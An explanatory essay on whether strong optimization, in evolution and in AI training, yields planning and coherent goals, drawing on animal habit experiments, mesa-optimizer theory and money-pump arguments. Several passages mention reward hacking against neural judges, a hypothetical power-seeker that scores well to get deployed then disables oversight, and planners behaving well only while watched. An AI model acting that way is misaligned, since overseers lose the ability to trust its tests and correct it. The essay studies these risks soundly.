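# Whether strong optimization produces goal-directed agents, in evolution and in machine learning

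## Two optimizers and the claim about what they produce

An optimizer is a process that searches through many possibilities for those that score well on some measure. Natural selection is an optimizer that, over billions of years, has filled the planet with organisms that are good at surviving and reproducing. Neural network training, the method behind current AI systems, is another. Nobody designs the mechanisms inside the organisms or the trained networks. The search finds them, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they are.

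AI researchers disagree about what optimization produces when the measure is demanding. Some think enough pressure for competence tends to produce agents that plan towards goals and hold those goals consistently. Others reply that evolution, the only long-run case on record, mostly produced habits, drives such as hunger, and heuristics, which are simple rules that work well in the conditions where selection shaped them.

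### Natural selection

Wolves differ in leg length. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they are more likely to live to breed. Their pups tend to have long legs too, so the trait spreads over the generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses this example from Darwin to show why repetition matters, since many rounds of selection could turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

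Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced the argument for natural selection to three conditions. Individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents' reproductive success correlates with their offspring's. These conditions don't require genes, so cultural inheritance would also work. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

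The simplest case Lewontin describes took place in a test tube. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants. When the tube also contained a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If those rates held for an hour, each mutant molecule would leave about 42,000 times as many copies as each original one. The RNA's sequence varied, copying speed was the score, and the faster sequence took over the tube.

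### Training a neural network

A neural network is a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write the formula, and training sets the weights. Developers rarely publish the details of their leading models, so the best-documented examples are open models from 2024 and early 2025.

One of these is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe in *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its 405 billion weights start as random numbers. The network receives a stretch of text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens, and assigns a probability to each of the 128,256 tokens that could come next. The training program then calculates, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have made the token that did come next more probable, and shifts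 the weight a little in that direction. This procedure is called gradient descent. Meta ran it over 15.6 trillion tokens.

In training, the weights vary, the probability of the true token is the score, and each round starts from the previous round's weights. There is no population of competing networks, and readers of the online essay *Optimisation* have argued over whether this counts as selection. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, replies that under a few assumptions the expected change in an evolving trait also follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Evolution and gradient descent differ in other ways too. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* stresses, for example, that developers choose the training environment.

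Training on prediction yields a network that can continue almost any text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published the numbers for a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each step the model received 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic, and wrote 16 answers to each. A simple program checked the final answers. Each answer then received a score relative to its group of 16:

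score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. This leaves out an equally weighted reward for correct formatting. The right answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then shifts the weights to make answers like the right ones more probable and answers like the wrong ones less probable, with limits on how much the model can change at once. After 10,400 steps, accuracy on an American mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not constrain how the model reasoned.

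Anthropic reported in its *Persona selection model* that post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, grew substantially in scale during 2025, and it expected the trend to continue.

### Selection by performance

Both optimizers act on how well a variant performs, so its inner workings matter only so far as they affect performance. *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* (Rosenberg, 2001), a philosopher's comment on why nature so often does one job in several ways, states that whatever selects for effects "cannot discriminate between differing structures with identical effects".

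The standard arithmetic of selection gives the same result. Take a gene with two versions, A and a, in a population where each animal carries two copies. Let p be the share of A in this generation and q the share of a, and let u, v and w be the fitness of animals that carry AA, Aa and aa. The share of A in the next generation is then

p′ = (up² + vpq) ÷ (up² + 2vpq + wq²)

If AA animals do best and aa animals worst, A spreads. If all three genotypes do equally well, the formula gives p′ = p and selection changes nothing, even if the two versions of the gene produce very different bodies. In the test tube, the original RNA and the resistant mutant both doubled every minute when the hindering chemical was absent, so neither had an advantage. Similarly, if all 16 of DeepSeek's answers earn the same reward, none scores above the group average, even if one came from careful calculation and another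 from a lucky guess.

Performance here includes resource use. A larger brain burns more energy, and a mechanism that takes up more of a network's capacity leaves less for everything else. Optimization therefore favours two mechanisms equally if they perform equally well, with equal resource use, in every situation that affects the score. They need not be equally common, because selection can only keep what mutation or the starting weights make reachable, and a search that finds one good solution may never find the other.

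The same limit applies to goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things would earn the same reward in training. Their behavior would differ only in a maze with a blue door and red objects that are not doors.

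How much this leaves open depends on how strong the optimization is. Strong optimization here means a search that tries many variants and keeps those that score best on a demanding measure. Its strength depends partly on the number of variants and partly on the precision of the score. DeepSeek's program graded about 5.3 million answers for R1-Zero alone. DeepSeek could optimize strongly for correct answers in mathematics because a rule can check them. It avoided using neural networks as judges for such tasks because it had found that long training against them leads to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score through flaws in the scoring. It had no such rule for general helpfulness, so it used neural networks as judges there, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training.

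Which mechanisms score well also depends on how difficult and varied the task is. A network that meets the same maze every time can store a list of turns. If the maze changes between attempts, the list is useless, though a rule such as "keep to the left-hand wall" may still work. If the mazes also contain loops, the wall rule starts to fail. Each new demand shrinks the set of mechanisms that score well, and the dispute over goal-directed agents is largely about which mechanisms remain when the demands are severe.

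### The planning claim and the unity claim

One candidate is an optimizer inside the product. A planner, for example, predicts the consequences of possible courses of action and searches for one that scores well. Hubinger and colleagues coined the term mesa-optimizer for a system that an optimizer has produced and that runs its own search; a plainer name is "learned optimizer". They warn against inferring a search from good results. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the searching. The essay *Optimisation* makes the same distinction between a hacker who gets into a secure system by predicting what will work and bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic without predicting anything.

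A learned optimizer has its own objective, which can differ from the measure used to select it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. On their account, plants merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, whereas human brains also search for ways to reach goals, few of which concern spreading genes. People who decide not to have children are using an evolved capacity for planning in a way that works against the genetic fitness it was selected for. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. Whether a training process is likely to produce a learned optimizer is a separate question, and the answer depends on features of the task and the training method.

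Two claims about strong optimization are easy to confuse. The planning claim is that strong pressure for competence tends to produce systems that choose actions by predicting their outcomes. The unity claim is stronger, and says that such pressure tends to produce systems whose actions all serve one consistent set of goals.

The planning claim can be true when the unity claim is false. Imagine a ground squirrel that knows its meadow well. When a fallen branch blocks its usual way to a patch of seeds, it plans a new route by comparing where two detours lead and taking the shorter one. But it also chooses the seeds over a mate, the mate over the safety of its burrow, and the burrow over the seeds, even though its hunger and the danger are the same each time. No single ranking of the three options fits these choices. An animal could easily behave like this if it had separate systems for feeding,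 mating and avoiding danger, each able to plan within its own domain and none in charge of the others.

A creature with several wants can still be unified. A squirrel that traded food against safety at a steady rate, for example, would have a single ranking that took both into account. Even those who expect goal-directed AI accept that evolution did not give humans a single aim. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that evolution could in principle have given people one overriding drive for descendants, but that it gave them a separate desire for hot meals. Being able to plan does not show that a creature with many such desires weighs them consistently.

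The gap between the claims also appears in the theory of learned optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume a system that searches will have a coherent objective. They consider this reasonable, but leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence.

### The parties

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend towards consistent preferences, because inconsistent preferences would lead them to waste resources. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that achieving difficult outcomes requires some process that searches for actions leading to them, whatever mechanism carries out the search. Soares, the institute's president, emphasizes persistence. He and Yudkowsky concede that a cure for Alzheimer's disease might come from a few simple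 drug discoveries, but expect that a machine able to cure ageing would have to be persistent and strategic, and that training machines on problems of that size will make them so even if no one intends it.

The sceptics hold different positions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has questioned whether theorems about consistent choice imply goal-directed behaviour, because any behaviour fits some goal. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, many of which operate only in particular contexts, rather than becoming the system's goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, has proposed that more intelligent systems may behave less coherently, which directly challenges the unity claim. Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, expects that highly capable AI could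 consist of many bounded services, with no need for a single agent pursuing its own goals.

### Why it matters for advanced AI

How an AI system behaves in conditions unlike its training depends on which of these pictures is right. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding model that is rewarded for passing tests and for high ratings from an automated judge. A system motivated by reward could get the highest possible score, and so could one that seeks long-term power and scores well in order to be deployed. A system with several limited or context-dependent motives could also do so, if each motive covered part of the training and they were weighted correctly.

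During training the three might be indistinguishable. A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes how they could behave differently afterwards. The power-seeker would have reason to disable oversight once it had the chance. A mixture of motives tuned to the training tasks would be unlikely to pursue a strategy that had no precedent in those tasks, or at least unlikely to pursue it competently. Mixtures could still be unsafe, since one of the motives could be to take control.

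If both claims hold, one wrong goal could affect everything a system does. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence that the system will behave well elsewhere, because a planner with long-term aims has reason to behave well while someone is watching. If neither holds, failures should occur mostly in situations that training covered badly, and broader testing should catch more of them. If only the planning claim holds, developers could see a system skilfully pursue an unwanted outcome in one setting and not pursue it at all in the next.

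## What counts as goal-directed, and how it is tested

The planning claim and the unity claim both depend on what it means for a system to have a goal. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers use at least three definitions, and they disagree even about whether bacteria have goals.

### Three definitions

The broadest definition is based only on behaviour. A system is goal-directed if it keeps moving towards some end state despite disturbances and can reach it from different starting points. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses the version defended by the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who called these properties persistence and plasticity. The human body shows both when it keeps the water content of its blood at about 90%. A bacterium climbing an oxygen gradient also shows both. It swims straight while the oxygen level rises and changes direction more often when the level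 falls, so it reaches oxygen from almost any starting point.

This end-state definition also covers a marble in a bowl, which reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a nudge. Nagel added a condition to exclude the marble, but Okasha finds that condition obscure and thinks no version of the definition has succeeded. The goal is also often unclear from the behaviour. Some plankton rise and sink each day with the light. Experiments with lamps can show that they respond to the light itself, but the behaviour probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators. The end state may not even exist, as when a salmon heads for its home stream after the stream has dried up.

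The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a system has goals if ascribing beliefs and goals to it is a useful way to predict what it will do, and that it is a mistake to ask whether the goals are also "real". This definition includes anything whose goal is easier to guess than its mechanism, so whether a system qualifies depends on what the observer knows. An engineer with a thermostat's wiring diagram, for example, gains nothing by ascribing to it a desire for warmth. The definition also cannot settle the planning claim, because a planner and a good set of heuristics may be equally easy to predict by ascribing the same goal to both.

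Psychologists who study animal learning use a narrower definition. They call an action goal-directed if it depends on what outcome the animal expects and how much the animal currently values that outcome. A habit is a learned response to a situation, and it persists even when its outcome has lost its value. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) illustrates the difference with a light switch. Someone may press the switch because they want to read, or out of habit when they walk into a dark room. In the second case, they may keep pressing it for days after it has broken.

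Anthony Dickinson, a Cambridge psychologist, turned this outcome definition into two criteria. The action must be sensitive to the present value of its outcome and to whether it causes that outcome. Okasha considers the causal criterion too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which action produces which reward. He would accept behaviour as goal-directed when it is too flexible and complex to explain any other way, though he admits that this is vaguer. A test of the planning claim, however, has to examine the causal link between action and outcome, because predicting an outcome depends on it.

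### Making the reward worthless

The standard test of the value criterion is outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food worthless to the animal, either by letting it eat its fill or by injecting it after a meal with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the experimenter returns the animal to the lever and counts its presses without delivering any food.

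The food must be withheld during the test, because if pressing still produced the sickening pellets, the animal could learn then that pressing has bad results. When no food arrives, a drop in pressing has to come from combining two things the animal learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

Adams and Dickinson (1981) reported the founding result in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received another without having to press. According to Nelson, each rat earned 50 rewards for one press each and another 50 for an average of nine presses each. The experimenters then used illness to give one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an equally strong aversion to the other food. In a test without food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls.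 A second experiment, which alternated the two foods within every session, gave the same result.

This was hard to reconcile with the theory that had dominated the field for much of the century, which held that reward simply strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. A rat that had learned only that connection would have no memory of which food the lever produced, so its pressing should not depend on which food made it ill.

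The test of the causal criterion is contingency degradation, in which the reward also comes free. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use the usual measure of how much an action matters:

ΔP = probability of reward after the action − probability of reward without it

In training, pressing a key earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing never did, so ΔP, the chance of a reward with a press minus the chance without one, was 0.6. Giving coins 60% of the time without a press would have made ΔP zero and pressing pointless. Molinero and colleagues raised that rate to 90%, which made ΔP −0.3. Each press then lowered the chance of a reward, so someone who tracks the effect of pressing should stop.

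### From goal-directed action to habit

Adams followed up in 1982 by varying the amount of training. Rats earned either 100 or 500 rewards, one for each press, before some of them acquired an aversion to the food. In the test without food, the aversion reduced pressing among the rats that had earned 100 rewards but not among those that had earned 500. When the food came back, both groups with the aversion pressed less than their controls, so the heavily trained rats had learned that the food was bad, even though they had kept pressing in the earlier test.

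Habit formation depended on more than the number of presses. Nelson describes another of Adams's groups, which made about as many presses as the 500-reward rats but earned only 100 rewards. These rats remained goal-directed when Adams packed the training into two days, but formed habits when he spread it over ten. Schedules that reward the first press after some time has passed also produce habits sooner than schedules that base rewards on the number of presses. Pressing faster earns little extra on a timed schedule, so the rat experiences a weaker connection between effort and reward.

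Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, argues that whether a behavior becomes a habit depends on how predictable the reward is. Bouton's group trained rats to press a lever only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, devaluation still reduced their pressing, whereas rats that can press throughout a session may form a habit after about 360 rewards. In that experiment, only half the tones brought a reward. When every tone brought at least one, the rats did form habits. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once they can predict the result.

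*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results. Twenty-seven mice trained for either two days or seven, pressing for a chocolate or vanilla drink on a timed schedule. Each mouse then took a ten-minute test twice, once after drinking freely of the flavour it had worked for and once after drinking freely of the other. The two-day mice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, while the seven-day mice pressed about equally in both tests. In a separate test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the clock. The seven-day mice pressed more than the two-day mice and so received fewer drinks. Inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, made heavily trained mice sensitive again to the value of the drink and the consequences of pressing.

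Habits can be accurate and can consist of long sequences of actions, so neither accuracy nor length is good evidence that an animal is predicting anything. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers went with which signal. After they were given an aversion to the food pellets, they still chose the correct lever, and they pressed it as often as rats with no aversion until the pellets were delivered again. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe recordings from rats running a maze. As the runs became routine, activity in the dorsolateral striatum concentrated at the start and end, which suggests that the brain had come to treat the whole run as one unit.

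Rats do not always make this shift. Colwill and Rescorla trained several responses and rewards in the same animals and found that heavily practised responses remained as sensitive to devaluation as moderately practised ones. Rats that do form a habit must still know what the lever produces, because in an experiment Nelson cites, inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex made overtrained rats goal-directed again.

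### When weak devaluation looks like habit

Habits have been harder to produce in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that three days of practice pressing keys for snacks made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five failed attempts to show that longer training has this effect. In one experiment, participants pressed a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist, and the experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes so that its shock was no longer possible. Participants who had practised each response 33 times were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that shock than those who had practised twice.

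Contingency tests have also failed to show that extensive practice makes people less sensitive to the consequences of a response. In the first of three experiments by Molinero and colleagues, participants practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in six. When pressing began to cost them coins, they went from making the heavily practised response in 90% of the available one-second windows to 38%, and the other from 88% to 36%.

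In two further attempts to repeat the 2009 result, longer training again made no difference, but most participants in both the short- and long-training groups kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these participants still wanted the snack. The participants knew they wouldn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later.

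Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced snacks with money. Their 107 students earned diamonds and gold bars, both worth cash, and then read that one of the two would now reduce their winnings. This time 71 participants clearly changed their behaviour. The other 36 changed less, though most still shifted in the right direction. Longer training did not produce more habits. Of the 52 people who practised for three days, 40 clearly changed their behaviour, compared with 31 of the 55 who practised for one day. The participants who changed less also rated the devalued reward as more pleasant than the others did. In the two snack experiments, too, people whose liking for the snack had fallen less changed their behaviour less.

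These correlations are modest, between about 0.2 and 0.3, so weak devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits. But it does make continued pressing ambiguous, since the animal may be acting from habit or may still want the reward. Reduced pressing in a well-controlled experiment is good evidence of goal-directed action. The rodent results are more reliable because Adams checked that the aversion had taken hold, and because the mice in Manusky and colleagues' study also failed a test that did not depend on devaluation.

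### Four properties that can come apart

Passing a devaluation test shows that an animal predicts an outcome and values it. Discussions of goal-directed systems often add two more properties, consistency across contexts and having a single goal, but none of these four properties guarantees the others.

An animal can predict the outcome of an action correctly but still value that outcome as it did before something changed. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water and then fell ill once. Afterwards, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again since the illness. On the researchers' interpretation, the other rats still expected sugar water from the lever but valued it as they had before the illness. Other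 laboratories found that pressing dropped immediately, and Balleine and colleagues think the results differ because of how close the action is to the reward. They trained rats to perform two actions in sequence. A single illness reduced the second action immediately, but reduced the first only after the rats had tasted the sugar water again.

An animal capable of goal-directed action may still choose inconsistently across contexts. Bouton reports that moving a rat to a different box can restore goal-directed control of a habit. The same rat may therefore work in one box for a pellet it would refuse to eat, but not work for that pellet in another box. No stable ranking of pellets against effort fits both choices, even though the rat can predict and evaluate the outcome.

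Having a single goal is even more demanding, and the unity claim does not require it. The squirrel that trades food against safety at a steady rate would satisfy the claim. An experiment with one lever and one food cannot show how an animal trades that food against anything else. Of the four properties, the planning claim requires only prediction and valuation, while the unity claim also requires consistency across contexts.

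### Five test cases

A cactus's spines protect it, but they are fixed, and the biologist Ernst Mayr held that fixed features have functions and not goals. The pores in the plant's skin are a better candidate for goal-directedness. Most cacti open them at night, when less water evaporates, and many keep them shut through a drought. This preserves water as conditions change, which is enough for the end-state definition. The outcome definition would require the plant to represent a future water shortage and act to prevent it, and this behavior gives no reason to think it does.

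A thermostat comes close to passing one of the laboratory tests. Turning down the dial lowers the target and stops the heating at once, much as a rat stops pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. But if an electrician wired the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it would turn the air conditioner on in a cold room and leave it on as the room got colder. The thermostat compares the room's temperature with a target, but it has no information about what its switch does.

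The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of an animal that only seems to have a plan. *Sphexishness and Capability* tells the story in its usual form. The wasp digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket with her sting and stores it beside her eggs as food for the young. Before dragging the cricket in, she leaves it at the entrance and inspects the burrow. If an experimenter meanwhile moves the cricket a few inches away, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, supposedly however many times the experimenter moves it. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as proof that insect behaviour is rigid.

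*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the observation to the French naturalist Henri Fabre in 1879 and follows the experiments up to 1985. Their results contradict the story's simple message, so the wasp is poor evidence that insects are automata. The results don't show that she plans either, because behaviour that varies can come from a rule with several conditions. Even endless inspection would not have settled the question, since checking a burrow before filling it is a reasonable rule. A test of the outcome definition would have to change what the cricket is worth to the wasp, or what dragging it achieves.

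A traditional chess program meets all three definitions. It works out the positions its moves could lead to, scores them and picks the move with the best prospects. If a programmer reverses the scoring so that losing counts as winning, the program will start giving its pieces away on the next move, because it predicts the same positions but scores them differently. A program that had only memorized good moves would keep playing to win. The chess program also pursues a single goal consistently, but this is easy to achieve because it has no choices to make outside chess.

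The hardest case is a network that pursues whatever goal it is given. Such a network might receive an instruction, such as "fetch the red block", along with a picture of the room. A new instruction changes its behaviour immediately, which again resembles a devaluation test. But the network may not be predicting the results of its actions, since training could have stored a suitable response to each combination of instruction and scene. A better test would be to change what one of its actions does, let the network observe the change, and check whether it switches to another action. Whether the network is consistent depends on how its goal is described. It has no stable preference between red and blue blocks, but it might be said to have one constant goal, carrying out instructions. Giving it conflicting instructions, or none, would show whether that description helps predict its behaviour.

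### Agents by training history

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, draws the line differently, based on how a system was trained. In supervised learning, the training program gives the system the correct output for each input. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, learned this way. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its output affects what it encounters next. Butlin's example is DQN, a 2015 network that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels and the score. Butlin argues that systems like DQN are agents and that systems like AlexNet are not.

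The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system acts when it has learned to respond to some feature of its surroundings through an internal state that tracks that feature. This definition covers a bird that has learned to peck at red pellets, but also the image classifier AlexNet, which has learned to output "panda" when its internal activity matches pictures of pandas. AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin thinks agency also requires instrumental value, meaning that training must favour outputs because of what they make possible later. AlexNet doesn't meet this requirement because its labels have no effect on which picture comes next.

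DQN's learning rule shows how this can happen. The network estimates a value Q for each action a in each state s. After acting, it receives a reward R, arrives in a new state s′ and adjusts its estimate in proportion to the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where a′ is the best action available in the new state and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where picking up a coin earns 10 points and ends the game, while staying outside earns 1 point and ends it. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and each adjustment removes the whole error. The first time the system picks up the coin, its estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so opening the door now has a value of 9. From then on the system prefers the door to the certain point outside.

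A system trained this way need not plan. DQN never predicts the next screen. Its values summarise past rewards, so if coins became worthless, a trained copy that could no longer learn would keep opening the door. In a rat, that would count as a habit. Butlin states that the account does not aim to separate goal-directed from habitual behaviour. The account also excludes some planners. A chess program with rules and scoring written entirely by hand does not count as an agent, because it has learned nothing.

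On Butlin's account, whether a language model is an agent depends on which stages of training it has gone through. A network that has only learned to predict the next word of existing text is not an agent, because its predictions during training never affected what it read next. DeepSeek-R1-Zero appears to qualify, because during training each word it wrote became part of its input and the reward depended on the whole answer.

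One objection to Butlin's account concerns a system trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement-trained agent. DeepSeek did something similar when it trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model, without using reinforcement learning on them. A perfect copy would behave exactly like the original, yet only the original would count as an agent. Butlin accepts this implication, because the original's training depended on the consequences of its actions, whereas the copy's depended only on how well it matched the examples. Butlin also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, assembled by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first, and argues that it is hard to distinguish DQN from AlexNet by present causes alone, since neither does much reasoning before it responds.

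That reply may be right about the word "agent", but it is little help in predicting behaviour. If the original seizes an opportunity that its training never covered, a perfect copy will too. A system's training history is evidence about which mechanisms it is likely to contain, but only an intervention such as devaluation, or an examination of its internal workings, can show whether it now has one that predicts and evaluates outcomes.

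## The argument that selection against waste yields consistent goals

The best-known argument for the unity claim comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Steve Omohundro put forward a version in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. It has four steps:

1. A system that chooses inconsistently can lose things it values and get nothing in return.
2. Strong optimization removes such waste.
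3. The systems that remain choose as if they were maximizing expected utility.
4. A system that maximizes expected utility is goal-directed.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, distinguishes a system that calculates expected utilities from one that merely behaves as though it did. The argument from selection against waste requires only the behaviour, which a good set of heuristics could also produce. Even if every step of the argument held, it would leave open whether the system plans.

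### Expected utility

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are:

EU(action) = sum, over all possible states of the world, of (probability of the state × utility of the action's outcome in that state)

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) has an example with fruit. Suppose you value an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take one of your apples and flip a fair coin, giving you an orange for heads or three plums for tails. The expected utility of the bet is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Keeping the apple is worth 1, so you should take the bet.

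John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over sure outcomes and gambles fit this formula, for some set of utilities, if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms.

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
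- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, and keep B when the risk is large enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero.

Defenders of the argument use money pumps to connect the theorem's axioms with waste, which is not part of the theorem itself. A money pump is a sequence of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards.

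### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for any swap it likes. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers C in exchange for A and 1 unit, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C on the same terms, and then A for B. The agent now has A again but only 7 units, and nothing in its preferences stops it from repeating the same trades.

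Any consistent ranking of A, B and C would have prevented the loss. There are six such rankings without ties, and the argument gives no reason to expect one rather than another, so it doesn't determine what the agent's goals will be.

Circular preferences can waste resources even when there is no trader. Omohundro's example is a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and who therefore wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Inconsistent exchange rates are also wasteful, as in Yudkowsky's example of Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than she started with.

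A money pump for violations of the independence axiom uses a choice that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. In Yudkowsky's version, most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of x. The first preference requires 0.9x to be less than 1. The second requires 0.45x to be more than 0.5, and therefore 0.9x to be more than 1, so no value of x satisfies both.

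To exploit this, a trader sets a switch to "certain million" and announces a coin flip that pays nothing on heads and whatever the switch selects on tails. Before the flip, the player has a 50% chance of $1 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to the 90% gamble and have a 45% chance of $5 million instead. If the coin lands tails, the player prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move the switch back, which leaves the switch where it started and the player two pennies poorer.

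Yudkowsky presents these cases as illustrations rather than proofs, and accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation to achieve.

### Inconsistency without loss

Nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. The closest case, which Bales takes from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book on money pumps, is an agent that refuses any risk of C. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of C, and the same to avoid a chance of 0.01% or less. Each penny removes some risk, so the agent suffers no sure loss, though its choices may look foolish.

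Completeness is a bigger problem for the argument, because an agent that violates it cannot be an expected-utility maximizer. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that agents can violate it safely. Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You may have no preference between them. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar piles would make you prefer that pile. If you still have no preference even with the extra dollar, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

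A pump for completeness works as follows. Let A be the egg with the extra dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A. A trader offers B for A, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept again, which leaves it with the egg but not the dollar.

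The agent could have refused either trade without acting against its preferences, so the pump doesn't force a loss. Thornley proposes preventing the loss with a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent refuses A− and keeps the album, and its preferences remain incomplete.

Thornley also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against a preference if the agent foresees the trades and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent had to choose between B and C after giving up A, and the rule excluded B as worse than A. A conflict would arise only if the agent preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given up A for a choice between two worse options.

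AI safety writers have often cited theorems as proof that an agent must maximize expected utility or suffer avoidable losses. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Rohin Shah replied with a short proof that an agent has no circular preferences if it cannot be money-pumped, or led through a series of trades to a sure loss. Thornley accepted the proof, but noted that having no circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility.

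The main reply on completeness is that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses but still misses gains. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such an agent could commit itself to more complete preferences and do better even by its original ones. Suppose an agent wants food and safety, has no rate of exchange between them, and refuses any trade that would leave it with less of either. Half the trades it is offered would bring 3 units of food for 1 of safety, and the other half would bring 3 units of safety for 1 of food. If it accepted them all, it would gain an average of 1 unit of each per trade, but it would then be trading food against safety much as an agent with complete preferences might.

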